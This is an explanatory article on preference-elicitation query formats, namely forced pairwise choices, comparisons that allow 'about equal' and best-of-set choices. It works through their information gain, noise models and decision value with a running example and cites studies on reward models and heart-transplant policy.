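# Response formats for preference queries: yes/no comparisons, comparisons with a don't-know answer, and choosing the best of a set

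## What a preference query asks and what its answer means

A preference query is a question that shows a person, the respondent, one or more options and asks for a judgement on them. The replies it permits are its answer set. The learner is the person or computer program that asks the questions and works out the respondent's preferences from the replies. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gave a formal version in which each query has a finite set of possible responses and the learner asks queries to make a good decision for the respondent later.

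Preference queries commonly use one of three answer sets. A yes/no comparison has exactly two allowed answers, as when a waiter asks "still or sparkling?" This is also a forced choice, because the diner cannot decline to choose. Some yes/no comparisons set a single option against a fixed reference, as when a buyer asks "would you take £50 for it?" A comparison with a don't-know answer also allows a reply such as "about the same", which an optician will usually accept when asking whether letters look clearer on a red or a green background. In the eye examinations in *Red and green defocus curves and duochrome test in different age groups*, the examiners were looking for equal clarity because it marked the right lens. The optician's question is about clarity rather than liking, but it has the same set of answers. In a best-of-set query, the person names only the best option, as when a customer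 picks one scoop from eight flavours of ice cream and says nothing about the other seven.

Preference queries are used when someone has to act on preferences that nobody has written down. In decision support, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people to compare possible results of the American heart-transplant system. Each result was described by six numbers, such as life years gained per donor and miles travelled per heart, and people could also answer "Too close to call". Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, designed comparisons for officials in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people were homeless on a given night and 22,769 housing units came free in a year. Market researchers run conjoint studies, in which a consumer chooses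 between products that differ in several attributes and the analyst infers which attributes mattered. Vayanos and colleagues say such surveys usually have about ten queries, to avoid tiring people.

Robots can also learn from comparisons. For *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues had people watch a robot make two different movements and choose the one they preferred. In a driving-simulator example from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the car drives erratically before any comparisons, keeps its lane after 30 and avoids collisions after 70. Developers of language models use comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores a language model's responses. Annotators usually see a prompt and two responses and select the better one, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Language models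 can also be the respondents. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they must choose between states of the world.

### Utility as weights times features

To get from replies to preferences, the learner needs some picture of what lies behind the replies. The usual one is utility, a number for each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. In principle the numbers could follow any pattern. In practice most work assumes a linear form, in which the learner describes each option by a list of features, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up:

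$$u(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d$$

The learner can see the option's features $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and is trying to find the respondent's weights. Doubling all the weights changes no preference, so the learner can fix their scale, for instance by requiring them to add up to 1.

In the running example, a user wants an explanation and cares about two qualities, thoroughness with weight w and brevity with weight 1 − w. Option A is thorough and long, with features (1, 0). Option B is short and thin, with features (0, 1). Option C does fairly well on both, with features (0.7, 0.7). Their utilities are w for A, 1 − w for B, and 0.7 for C regardless of w. The learner starts with no information about this user, so it treats w as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

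Between A and B, a user with w above 0.5 prefers A and a user with w below 0.5 prefers B. When C is added, A is best only when w is above 0.7, B is best only when w is below 0.3, and C is best in between. If C had scored only 0.5 on both features, it would never have beaten both A and B, and would have tied with them only at w = 0.5.

A linear utility cannot represent interactions between features, such as a user who values thoroughness only when the topic is unfamiliar. People also often don't weigh every feature. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) fitted several decision rules to people's choices between homes and between films, and found that only 40% of participants used full weighing and adding. The others took shortcuts, though one of the shortcuts, looking at a single attribute, is just a linear utility with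 one weight above zero. One reason to accept the simplification is practical. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if utilities rise with each feature but have no further structure, finding the best option for just two people can take communication that grows exponentially with the number of features. The linear form also predicts fairly well. After learning weights for each of their 26 respondents, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each one ten more random comparisons, and the weights matched 80% of the replies that named a preference. Language models that also read the respondents' written explanations did no better than the weights.

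### Why the learner does not just ask for the weights

The standard reason for not asking users for w directly, which would be quicker, is that they cannot supply it. Boutilier calls utility functions very difficult for users to assess. Vayanos and colleagues assume that respondents do not know their own weights, since otherwise they would just report them. They add that a housing official can choose between two policies but would find it very hard to set out a full preference profile. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) says in passing that reporting utilities is typically too much to ask of people. Writing about language models, Halpern and colleagues make the related point that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can specify it.

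People do have some access to the weights behind their choices. Morris and colleagues had people make 100 choices between options with nine attributes each, then state how much weight they had put on each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the weights inferred from the choices, with an average correlation per person of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes to rent and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. However, participants had just made 100 choices when they stated their weights, so a learner that skips the choices cannot count on the same accuracy.

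An attribute's weight also means little without the range of its values. If every flat on a list costs between £900 and £950, price should hardly affect the choice, however much the tenant cares about money. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on this. When people stated the importance of attributes directly, their weights did not change with the range at all. With two other, more careful methods, the weights did change, but too little. One of these methods was swing weighting, in which people judge how much it would matter to move each attribute from its worst level to its best.

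Swing weighting and choices can also give very different weights. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, a study of lung-cancer patients, five-year survival had 59–63% of the total weight when inferred from choices and 31–33% under swing weighting. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, a study of glucose monitors for people with diabetes, the most important attribute had 14.9 times the weight of the least important when inferred from choices and 1.4 times under swing weighting. Neither study had true weights to check against, so the gap does not prove that the weights from choices were right. The better argument for choices is that they resemble the decision the learner will make on the person's behalf.

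That decision may not require exact weights. A learner that only has to choose A, B or C for the user can stop once it has determined whether w is below 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.7, or above 0.7.

### Answers as regions of possible weights

Suppose for now that respondents never make mistakes. Then each answer rules out some weights. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes a loop in which the learner designs a query based on the weights still possible, observes the choice, shrinks the set of possible weights, and repeats.

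If the user faces a forced choice between A and B and picks A, the learner keeps the values of w above 0.5 and discards the others. With more features the principle is the same. Preferring x to y means that the weighted sum of the feature differences is positive:

$$w \cdot (x - y) > 0$$

The weights that satisfy this form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary where the two options have equal utility. This is easy to draw with three features, because weights that add up to 1 then fill a triangle. Each forced comparison cuts the triangle in two along a straight line, which the learner picks by choosing the options to compare.

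A yes/no comparison against a fixed reference also narrows the range of possible utilities. Boutilier (2009) gives the example of the standard gamble, in which the respondent says whether they would take a certain outcome over a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, "yes" means the certain outcome has utility at least p. Boutilier lists these as bound queries, since each answer tightens a bound on one number.

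A don't-know answer needs more care. Read strictly, "about equal" would mean that the two utilities are identical, and in the example only w = 0.5 satisfies that. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* points out that when weights vary smoothly across people, the probability of an exact tie is zero. The learner therefore gives the answer some width. Zilberstein and colleagues allow a margin δ and take "Too close to call" to mean that the utilities differ by no more than δ:

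$$|w \cdot (x - y)| \le \delta$$

This region is a band around the dividing plane. With δ = 0.2, a user who calls A and B about equal has a w between 0.4 and 0.6. The band's width is meaningful only once the learner has fixed the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight also doubles the utility difference.

When "don't know" is also an option, the meaning of "A" depends on what the margin represents. If it is the smallest difference the user notices, a user who picks A must have a w above 0.6, and the three answers cover separate parts of the line. Zilberstein and colleagues instead treat the margin as room for error, so a user who picks A could have any w from 0.4 upwards, and the region for "A" overlaps the band. Both readings assume that a respondent who declines to choose finds the utilities close.

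In a best-of-set query, the user prefers the chosen option to every other option shown, so one answer gives several comparisons. If the user picks C from A, B and C, then C beats A, which means w is below 0.7, and C beats B, which means w is above 0.3. In general, an answer from a set of m options keeps only the weights on the correct side of each of m − 1 planes. These planes all pass through the point where every weight is zero, so the remaining weights form a cone with flat sides. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, define these regions explicitly and note that they partition the space of weights, so every possible respondent falls into exactly one, given a rule for ties. The answer doesn't rank the options that weren't chosen, so a user who picks C may prefer A to B or B to A.

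*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* classifies queries by the number of possible responses. A comparison with an "about equal" answer and a best-of-three query therefore belong to the same class, since each has three responses. However, the user's tolerance sets the comparison's middle region at 0.4 to 0.6, while the features of C set the best-of-three query's middle region at 0.3 to 0.7.

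### Answers with errors in them

People sometimes answer wrongly, and a hard cut can then remove the true weight. For example, if a user with w = 0.55 carelessly picks B over A, the learner discards every value above 0.5. Later truthful answers may contradict the mistaken one until no weights remain. Vayanos and colleagues handle this by letting each answer be off by some amount of utility, as long as the amounts add up to no more than a fixed total.

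The more common remedy is a response model, a formula for the probability of each allowed answer given the respondent's utilities. The simplest kind has fixed error rates, such as Boutilier's, which has one probability of a wrong "yes" and another of a wrong "no", however far the utility is from the reference. This is easy to compute with but an odd description of how people answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Nobody can answer that reliably, though most people could choose between 1 and 9.

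The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, makes errors depend on the gap between the options. The chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the utility difference:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

If A and B have equal utilities, the chance that the user chooses A is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's utility increases relative to B's. For a user with w = 0.8, A has utility 0.8 and B has 0.2. The difference is 0.6, so the formula gives about 65%, which describes a rather careless user. Multiplying all utilities by 5 raises the difference to 3 and the chance to about 95%. Under this model, the scale of the utilities therefore expresses how consistent the user is, although it made no difference to error-free answers. The formula has to be extended to allow for ties or more than two options.

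The heart-transplant study offers some support for the idea that errors depend on the gap between the options' utilities. The learned weights disagreed with 20% of the stated preferences, but most of these disagreements involved options whose estimated utilities were within 0.1 of each other. When Zilberstein and colleagues stopped counting those, the disagreement rate fell to 6.4%.

The same formula has a second meaning in reward models. Halpern and colleagues define the probability as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. The formula can therefore give 65% either because individual annotators waver or because 65% of them firmly prefer one response and 35% firmly prefer the other.

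Once it has a response model, the learner can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For each possible value of w, it takes the plausibility of that value before the answer and multiplies it by the probability that a user with that w would have answered as this one did. Then it rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid \text{query}, w)\; p(w)$$

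Suppose the learner starts with a density of 1 at every w, and the user picks A over B. Without errors, the density doubles to 2 above 0.5 and drops to 0 below. With a fixed error rate of 10%, it becomes 1.8 above and 0.2 below. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the density rises gradually with w. With the original utilities, it becomes about 1.29 at w = 0.8 and 0.71 at w = 0.2, and with utilities five times as large, it becomes about 1.91 and 0.09. Both models that allow errors keep the density above zero everywhere, so later answers can still raise it at a value of w that an early mistake had made unlikely.

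## How much an answer can tell in each format

Before asking a question, it helps to know which kind of answer will narrow the learner's beliefs about w the most. This narrowing is usually measured in bits, a unit from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon's theory covers messages sent over a noisy line. In a preference query, the message is the user's true preference, and the noise is the user's careless mistakes.

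### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict which of several outcomes will happen. If the outcomes have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, their entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because it is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy is highest, at $\log_2 m$ bits, when all $m$ outcomes are equally likely.

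For w, which can take any value between 0 and 1, an integral replaces the sum. If every value in a range is equally likely, halving the range lowers the entropy by 1 bit. The information gain of a query is the expected fall in the entropy of w once the learner has the answer. This quantity, also called mutual information, is symmetric: learning the answer reduces uncertainty about w by exactly as much as learning w would reduce uncertainty about the answer. The learner can therefore calculate it from the answer's side:

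$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid w)$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the learner. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be, because of noise, to someone who already knew w. Noise can only reduce the gain, so the gain is never more than the entropy of the answer, and a query with m allowed answers gives at most $\log_2 m$ bits. That is 1 bit for a yes/no comparison, 1.58 for a query with three allowed answers and 3 for a choice from eight flavours of ice cream.

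The bound applies to any choice from a fixed list. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies it to researchers who train a model eight times and keep the best run. Their choice can convey at most three bits about the test used to judge the runs. The bound covers only the choice itself, so more information can get through if the researchers also publish the scores, or if a customer adds "but only just" after naming a flavour.

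The bound also sets a minimum number of questions. Narrowing w to a thousandth of its original range takes about 10 bits, so it needs at least ten yes/no comparisons or seven queries with three possible answers. Simulations in *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the gains can come close to the ratio of the bounds. The learner had to work out which words people find positive, and with yes/no labels it needed 1,310 queries to reach 75% accuracy. It needed 468 when each simulated person instead picked the most positive or most negative of four words and labelled it, which gave each query eight possible answers, or up to 3 bits.

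### The running example without errors

If users never make mistakes, w determines every answer, so the noise term is zero and the gain is the entropy of the answer. Since w is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of each answer is the width of its region.

| Query | Chance of each answer | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 |
| A, "about equal" or B, with a tolerance of 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 1.52 |
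| Best of A, B and C | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 1.57 |

Both queries with three answers give about 1.5 times as much information as the forced choice. The difference of 0.05 bits between the two means little, because it depends on the numbers in the example. With a tolerance of one third, "about equal" would cover a third of the range, and the comparison would reach the maximum of 1.58 bits. The best-of-three query would reach the same maximum if C scored two thirds on both qualities. The learner can get closer to this maximum by choosing C's features, but it has no control over the user's tolerance.

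The effect of the tolerance is easy to work out. If "about equal" covers a share s of the range and the other two answers split the rest evenly, the gain is

$$H(s) + (1 - s)$$

where $H(s)$ is the entropy of an event with probability s. A user who notices very small differences and says "about equal" only 2% of the time still provides 1.12 bits. A user who says it 80% of the time provides 0.92 bits, which is less than the forced choice gives. The two formats break even when s is about 77%. This comparison flatters the forced choice, since it assumes that a user who finds most pairs about equal could still choose between them without error.

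An answer's information gain also depends on the learner's current beliefs. If earlier answers have established that w is above 0.5, asking about A and B again gives 0 bits, because the user's choice is already certain.

### What errors cost

Suppose the user picks the wrong option 10% of the time, regardless of w. A and B are still equally likely given what the learner has seen, so the entropy of the answer is still 1 bit. But even someone who knew w would predict the answer wrongly 10% of the time, which leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is therefore 0.53 bits. An error rate of one in ten removes nearly half the information because any of the ten answers could be the wrong one.

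Pallone and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They distinguish the true answer, which is the option with the highest utility, from the reply that the learner receives, and they make three assumptions:

- The weights and the question fully determine the true answer.
- Once the true answer is fixed, the reply does not depend on the weights or on earlier replies.
- Different true answers lead to different patterns of replies, so the learner can tell them apart in the long run.

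A noise channel lists the probability of each reply for each true answer. Write $u_z$ for the probability that the learner gives to true answer z before asking, and $f_z$ for the pattern of replies that z produces. Pallone and colleagues showed that the gain is

$$H\Big(\sum_z u_z f_z\Big) - \sum_z u_z H(f_z)$$

In this formula, the number of features, the options and the user's earlier replies affect the gain only through the predicted probabilities $u_z$. The highest gain that any set of probabilities can produce is the channel capacity, which is therefore an upper bound for every query with that noise channel.

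If the user errs at rate e and all wrong options are equally likely, the capacity for m options is

$$C = \log_2 m - H(e) - e \log_2 (m - 1)$$

With 10% errors, an answer gives at most 0.53 bits for a pair and 1.02 bits for a best-of-three query. To reach this maximum, the learner has to ask questions for which it assigns every true answer the same probability. In the running example, A, B and C split the range 0.3/0.4/0.3 and still give 1.01 bits. Pallone and colleagues proved that the loss is roughly proportional to the squared distance from the ideal split, so a small departure loses very little information.

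People may make more mistakes with three options than with two, so assuming equal error rates favors the larger set. But a best-of-three query still gives more information than a pairwise comparison with a 10% error rate until its own error rate reaches nearly 25%.

The capacity also doesn't change from one question to the next, so K questions can give at most K times the capacity in total. A greedy learner, which always asks the question with the highest immediate gain, reaches this total if it can find a question with the ideal split every time. In that case, planning several questions ahead cannot improve the result. Pallone and colleagues proved that such a question always exists when errors are evenly spread and the learner can invent options, but it may not exist when the learner has only a short list of real options.

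An extra option can also add no information. Pallone and colleagues proved that this happens when the replies of people who prefer one option look like a mixture of the replies of people who prefer the others. Suppose users whose best option is C never name it, perhaps because compromises seem dull, and instead toss a coin between A and B. Their replies are then an even mixture of those from people who prefer A and people who prefer B. The ideal question for this channel gives C no chance of being the true answer, so the learner may as well ask about a pair. Showing C anyway reduces the gain. With the 0.3/0.4/0.3 split, 40% of replies are coin tosses and the gain is 0.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for A against B when nobody errs. This problem cannot arise with only two options, as long as the two true answers lead to different replies.

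### Guesses and "don't know"

One possible explanation for the errors is that the user doesn't know the answer to 20% of questions and guesses at random. Half of these guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 10%, and a forced choice between A and B carries 0.53 bits.

If the user can say "don't know" instead of guessing, the learner gets a reliable answer worth 1 bit on 80% of questions and nothing on the other 20%, so the capacity rises to 0.80 bits. This holds even if a "don't know" carries no information about preferences, as when the user was distracted, because the improvement comes entirely from identifying which answers are reliable. To collect 8 bits, the learner needs at least 15 questions on average with the forced choice and 10 with the don't-know answer. Pallone and colleagues also derive 0.80 bits, as an upper limit on what a learner could get if the guesses were identified.

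A best-of-three query also benefits from a don't-know answer. If respondents guess on 20% of questions, the error rate is 13% and the capacity is 0.89 bits. If they can answer "don't know" instead of guessing, the capacity rises to 1.27 bits.

People may use the don't-know answer to avoid questions they could have answered. If all their remaining answers are correct, each carries 1 bit, so a comparison with a don't-know answer yields more information per question than the forced choice as long as the user declines fewer than 47% of questions. A user who declines 40%, half of them out of laziness, still provides 0.60 bits per question.

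#### When people guess because the options are close

Users are more likely to guess when they find two options about equally good. Suppose the user guesses between A and B exactly when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. The user still guesses 20% of the time and is wrong 10% of the time, but the forced choice now gives 0.80 bits instead of 0.53. The errors lose less information because the learner knows they occur only when w is near 0.5. If the user picks A, w may be slightly below 0.5, but it can't be below 0.4.

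Offering "about equal" to this user raises the gain from 0.80 to 1.52 bits, because the reply now identifies the middle region as well as preventing guesses. Bıyık and colleagues compared a learner that used "About Equal" replies with one that discarded them, using 100 simulated users in each of four robot tasks. Using the replies improved learning in three tasks and made very little difference in the fourth.

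Errors that depend on how close the options are violate the second assumption of Pallone and colleagues, because a user with w = 0.51 errs more often than one with w = 0.9, although both truly prefer A. The Bradley–Terry model also violates it. The general formula for information gain still applies, but the learner has to average over w. With the utilities multiplied by 5, a Bradley–Terry user picks the worse of A and B about 14% of the time, and an answer gives 0.54 bits. If the error rate were 14% at every value of w, the gain would be 0.42 bits. With the original utilities, the user is wrong 38% of the time, and an answer gives only 0.06 bits.

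Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives another reason why the noise may vary between questions. Two answers from a language model may be hard to compare because they are equally good, or because one contains a subtle error that takes effort to find. Either way, people's choices can split close to 50–50. Without attention, a person's reply is a fair coin toss, with the maximum entropy of 1 bit but zero gain. Xing shows that when attention is low, the gain is proportional to its square, so halving the attention means collecting about four times as many replies for the same gain. A learner that looks for unpredictable replies without subtracting the noise could therefore use most of its questions on comparisons that nobody can judge.

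#### What more forced choices cannot show

Guessing slows a learner down, but with enough forced choices it can still find one user's w. When the learner pools answers from many people, there are some facts it can't recover however many answers it collects. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, assume that people with no preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose. If 70% of replies are then for A, the share of people with no preference could be anything from 0 to 60%. At 60%, the other 40% all prefer A, and half of the guesses also go to A. Offering a don't-know answer lets the learner measure this share directly. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that the lost distinction may matter morally, since a reluctant choice may deserve less authority than a clear one.

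Even a don't-know answer does not show whether people disagree with each other or waver individually. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the learner has to ask the same person the same question again to tell the two apart. If two replies from one person differ as often as replies from two different people, all the disagreement comes from individuals wavering.

### Bits that do not change the decision

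Information gain treats all uncertainty about w as equally worth removing, but the learner does not need the exact weights to decide which explanation to show the user. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) say that often only a small part of the information is relevant to the decision.

The expected value of information measures the part that is. It is the expected utility of the best option after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best option without asking:

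$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{r} P(r)\, \max_x E[u(x) \mid r] \; - \; \max_x E[u(x)]$$

Here q is the query, r runs over the allowed answers, and x over the options the learner could choose. The result is in units of utility, not bits.

In the running example, the learner would show C if it could not ask anything, because C has a utility of 0.7 and A and B each have an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose the learner asks the user to choose between A and B, and the user picks A without error. Then w is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, so A is now a better choice than C. If the user picks B instead, B's expected utility rises to 0.75 in the same way. The question therefore raises the expected utility from 0.70 to 0.75, so it is worth 0.05.

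Now suppose that C is a much better explanation and scores 0.9 on both qualities. After the user picks A over B, A's expected utility is still 0.75. The learner shows C whichever one the user picks, so the answer gives 1 bit of information but has no value for this choice.

| Query, without errors | Bits when C scores 0.7 | Value when C scores 0.7 | Bits when C scores 0.9 | Value when C scores 0.9 |
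|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| A, "about equal" or B | 1.52 | 0.08 | 1.52 | 0 |
| Best of A, B and C | 1.57 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

When C scores 0.9, the best-of-three query gives the fewest bits, because the learner can predict that 80% of users will pick C. But it is the only one of the three queries that can change the decision, since it identifies the users who would be happier with A or B.

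A learner can waste any number of bits in this way. Once a user has picked A as the best of the three, ten more error-free comparisons with other options could narrow w to about a thousandth of its remaining range, but the learner would still show A after gaining those ten bits. *UpliftMem* (2026), a paper on what AI agents should retrieve from memory, describes the extreme case. If an answer revealed the exact difference between two options, the information gain would be infinite, but its value for the decision would be finite. In the paper's model, the two measures rank questions in the same order when the decision is a single choice between two fixed options, so the conflict arises when there are more options.

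The learner can also use the expected value of information to decide when to stop asking questions. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) suggests stopping when the next question is worth less than the user's time to answer it. Information measured in bits can't be used this way because it isn't in the same units as the user's time.

Its weakness is that choosing questions greedily, one at a time, is less safe. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) warns that this can overlook two questions that are useful only together. The example with C at 0.9 shows a mild form of the problem. Comparing A with B is worth nothing by itself, but it doubles the value of the next question, from 0.005 for comparing A with C straight away to 0.01 for comparing C with the winner of A against B. The first question would have been worth 1 bit if measured by information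 gain.

### What the bit counts leave out

Capacity is an upper limit, and a learner reaches it only with well-chosen questions and an accurate response model. The calculation also favours large sets when it assumes that people guess equally often however many options they see. If they guess on 20% of questions, the capacity is 0.53 bits for two options, 0.89 for three and 2.07 for ten, and adding another option always raises it. Pallone and colleagues call this misleading and advise against using entropy to choose the size of the set. They expect replies to get worse as the set grows, until people facing too many options give replies with no useful information.

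In simulations, they measured how often the learner wrongly predicted which of two randomly chosen options a user would prefer. Even when the rate of guessing stayed the same, a method that aimed directly at reducing these mistakes did so faster with pairs than with sets of three if there was a lot of noise or the learner already knew a good deal about the user.

Counting bits per question also leaves out the time and effort each question takes. A set of ten takes longer to read than a pair, and Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated that when people pick one word from a list, the information gain per second is highest with three options. Some people won't answer a tiring question at all. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) therefore weights a question's information gain by the chance that the person responds. With 10% errors in both formats,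 if people always answer a pair but skip a best-of-three query half the time, the best-of-three query drops from 1.02 bits to 0.51, just below the pair's 0.53.

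## Asking yes/no comparisons

"A or B?" and "would you pay £2 for A?" are both yes/no comparisons, so an answer to either carries at most one bit of information, but the information is different. Picking A over B shows that A has the higher utility for the user, though both explanations may still be poor. Being willing to pay £2 for A shows that A is worth at least £2 to the user, though B may still be better.

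### What a choice between two options reveals

Suppose a user who never makes mistakes prefers C to A and A to B. Then w is between 0.5 and 0.7, so A's lead over B, which is 2w − 1, could be anywhere from near 0 to 0.4. Repeating the questions only produces the same answers. Error-free comparisons of a fixed list of options therefore give their order but little information about the size of the gaps between them.

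The learner can do better if it can invent options and utility is linear. An explanation that scores t on both qualities has utility t for every user, so it can serve as a fixed reference. A user's choice between it and A shows whether w is above t. By varying t, the learner can find w to any desired precision.

When users make errors, how often their choices reverse indicates the size of the utility difference between the options. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who picks A over B 75% of the time has a utility difference of 1.1, and one who does so 90% of the time has a difference of 2.2, twice as much. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the second preference is 1.9 times as strong as the first. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) treats the two formulas as nearly interchangeable, which is fair for moderate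 preferences like these, but the formulas differ more for near-certain choices. A 99.9% preference is 6.3 times as strong as a 75% preference under Bradley–Terry, and 4.6 times as strong under the normal distribution.

The frequencies can also mislead whichever formula is used. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the model would treat the two corrections as equally important. Most datasets also have only one comparison for each pair of responses, which isn't enough to give a frequency, so a reward model has to rely on comparisons of similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a limit of this approach. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, their answers don't show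 whether a poem or a program has the higher utility.

Yes/no comparisons on individual prompts can fail to show which model a developer prefers overall. Suppose one model fixes a medical error on one prompt, and another improves the style on two. A developer who cares most about the error and a developer who cares most about style would prefer different models but give the same answers on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only such answers can always pick the right model. Asking which model is better overall would settle the choice, but they say a labeller might need weeks to decide.

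### Prices and gambles as references

A price gives the learner the same scale for every question. Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgements of how much an improved response was worth. They asked labellers for the amount, whereas a yes/no version would ask about one price at a time. Labellers reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing.

In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices. In a larger test with real labels, the two methods performed about equally, with prices favouring the better response 52% of the time and choices 51%. When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to the responses that labellers valued more, prices scored 57% and choices 53%, so prices helped mainly where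 labellers cared more. However, nobody paid the prices, and the researchers rescaled each labeller's prices to have the same spread, which hides any real difference between labellers in how much they cared.

The standard gamble uses probabilities instead of money. The user chooses between A for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, choosing A shows that its utility is at least p. A's utility equals the p at which the user is indifferent between the two. Repeating this for several options puts them on one scale, so the learner can compare the gaps between them as well as their order.

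The learner can also use milder lotteries. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) describe a design in which the learner picks two outcomes at random and asks whether the person would prefer a sure outcome halfway between them to a lottery over the two. In any of these designs, people who dislike gambling will choose the sure outcome more often. The utility should reflect that dislike if the eventual decision involves risk, but otherwise the dislike distorts it.

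It may also matter whether people choose or state a number. In many experiments, people choose the safer of two lotteries more often than the values they put on the lotteries would suggest. Some researchers conclude that people have no stable preferences, and others that one of the methods is biased. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that random error alone could produce the gap. For example, if everyone slightly prefers the safer lottery but errs 10% of the time when choosing and 30% when stating values, 90% will choose it and only 70% will value it more highly.

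O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 80–90% of 747 experiments were compatible with stable preferences. They then ran a more sensitive test on people who had done both tasks, and rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups. That test assumes that preferences and errors are normally distributed, which may explain some of the rejections. Overall, neither method made people consistently more cautious. But people tended to be more cautious when choosing if the options were a sure amount and a lottery with two outcomes, as in a standard gamble. A learner that combines yes/no gambles with stated values should therefore not assume that they match exactly.

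### A binary search, with and without mistakes

Each answer to a standard gamble shows whether A's utility is above or below p, so the learner can run a binary search by always setting p to the middle of the remaining range. Suppose A's true utility is 0.8, and "yes" means the user would choose A over the lottery.

| Question | p and answer, no mistakes | Range left | p and answer, first answer wrong | Range left |
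|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, yes | 0.5–1 | 0.5, no | 0–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75, yes | 0.75–1 | 0.25, yes | 0.25–0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875, no | 0.75–0.875 | 0.375, yes | 0.375–0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8125, no | 0.75–0.8125 | 0.4375, yes | 0.4375–0.5 |
| 5 | 0.78125, yes | 0.78125–0.8125 | 0.46875, yes | 0.46875–0.5 |

Five correct answers narrow the utility to 1/32 of the range. If the first answer is wrong, the search still ends with an equally narrow range, but the estimate is at least 0.3 too low. The four truthful answers that follow can only raise it to just below 0.5. This run of yeses doesn't reveal the mistake, because a user whose utility really was 0.49 would give the same answers. Later mistakes do less damage, and a wrong fifth answer would put the estimate only about 0.02 below the truth. If the user errs 10% of the time, all five answers are right in only 59% of searches.

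The simplest fix is for the learner to repeat each question until two answers agree. Each step is then right 97% of the time and the whole search 87% of the time, using about 11 questions on average. This assumes that errors are independent, but a user who remembers the last answer may just repeat it. Longer searches also need more repeats per step, because they have more steps that could go wrong. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) shows that its Bayesian alternative avoids these extra repeats.

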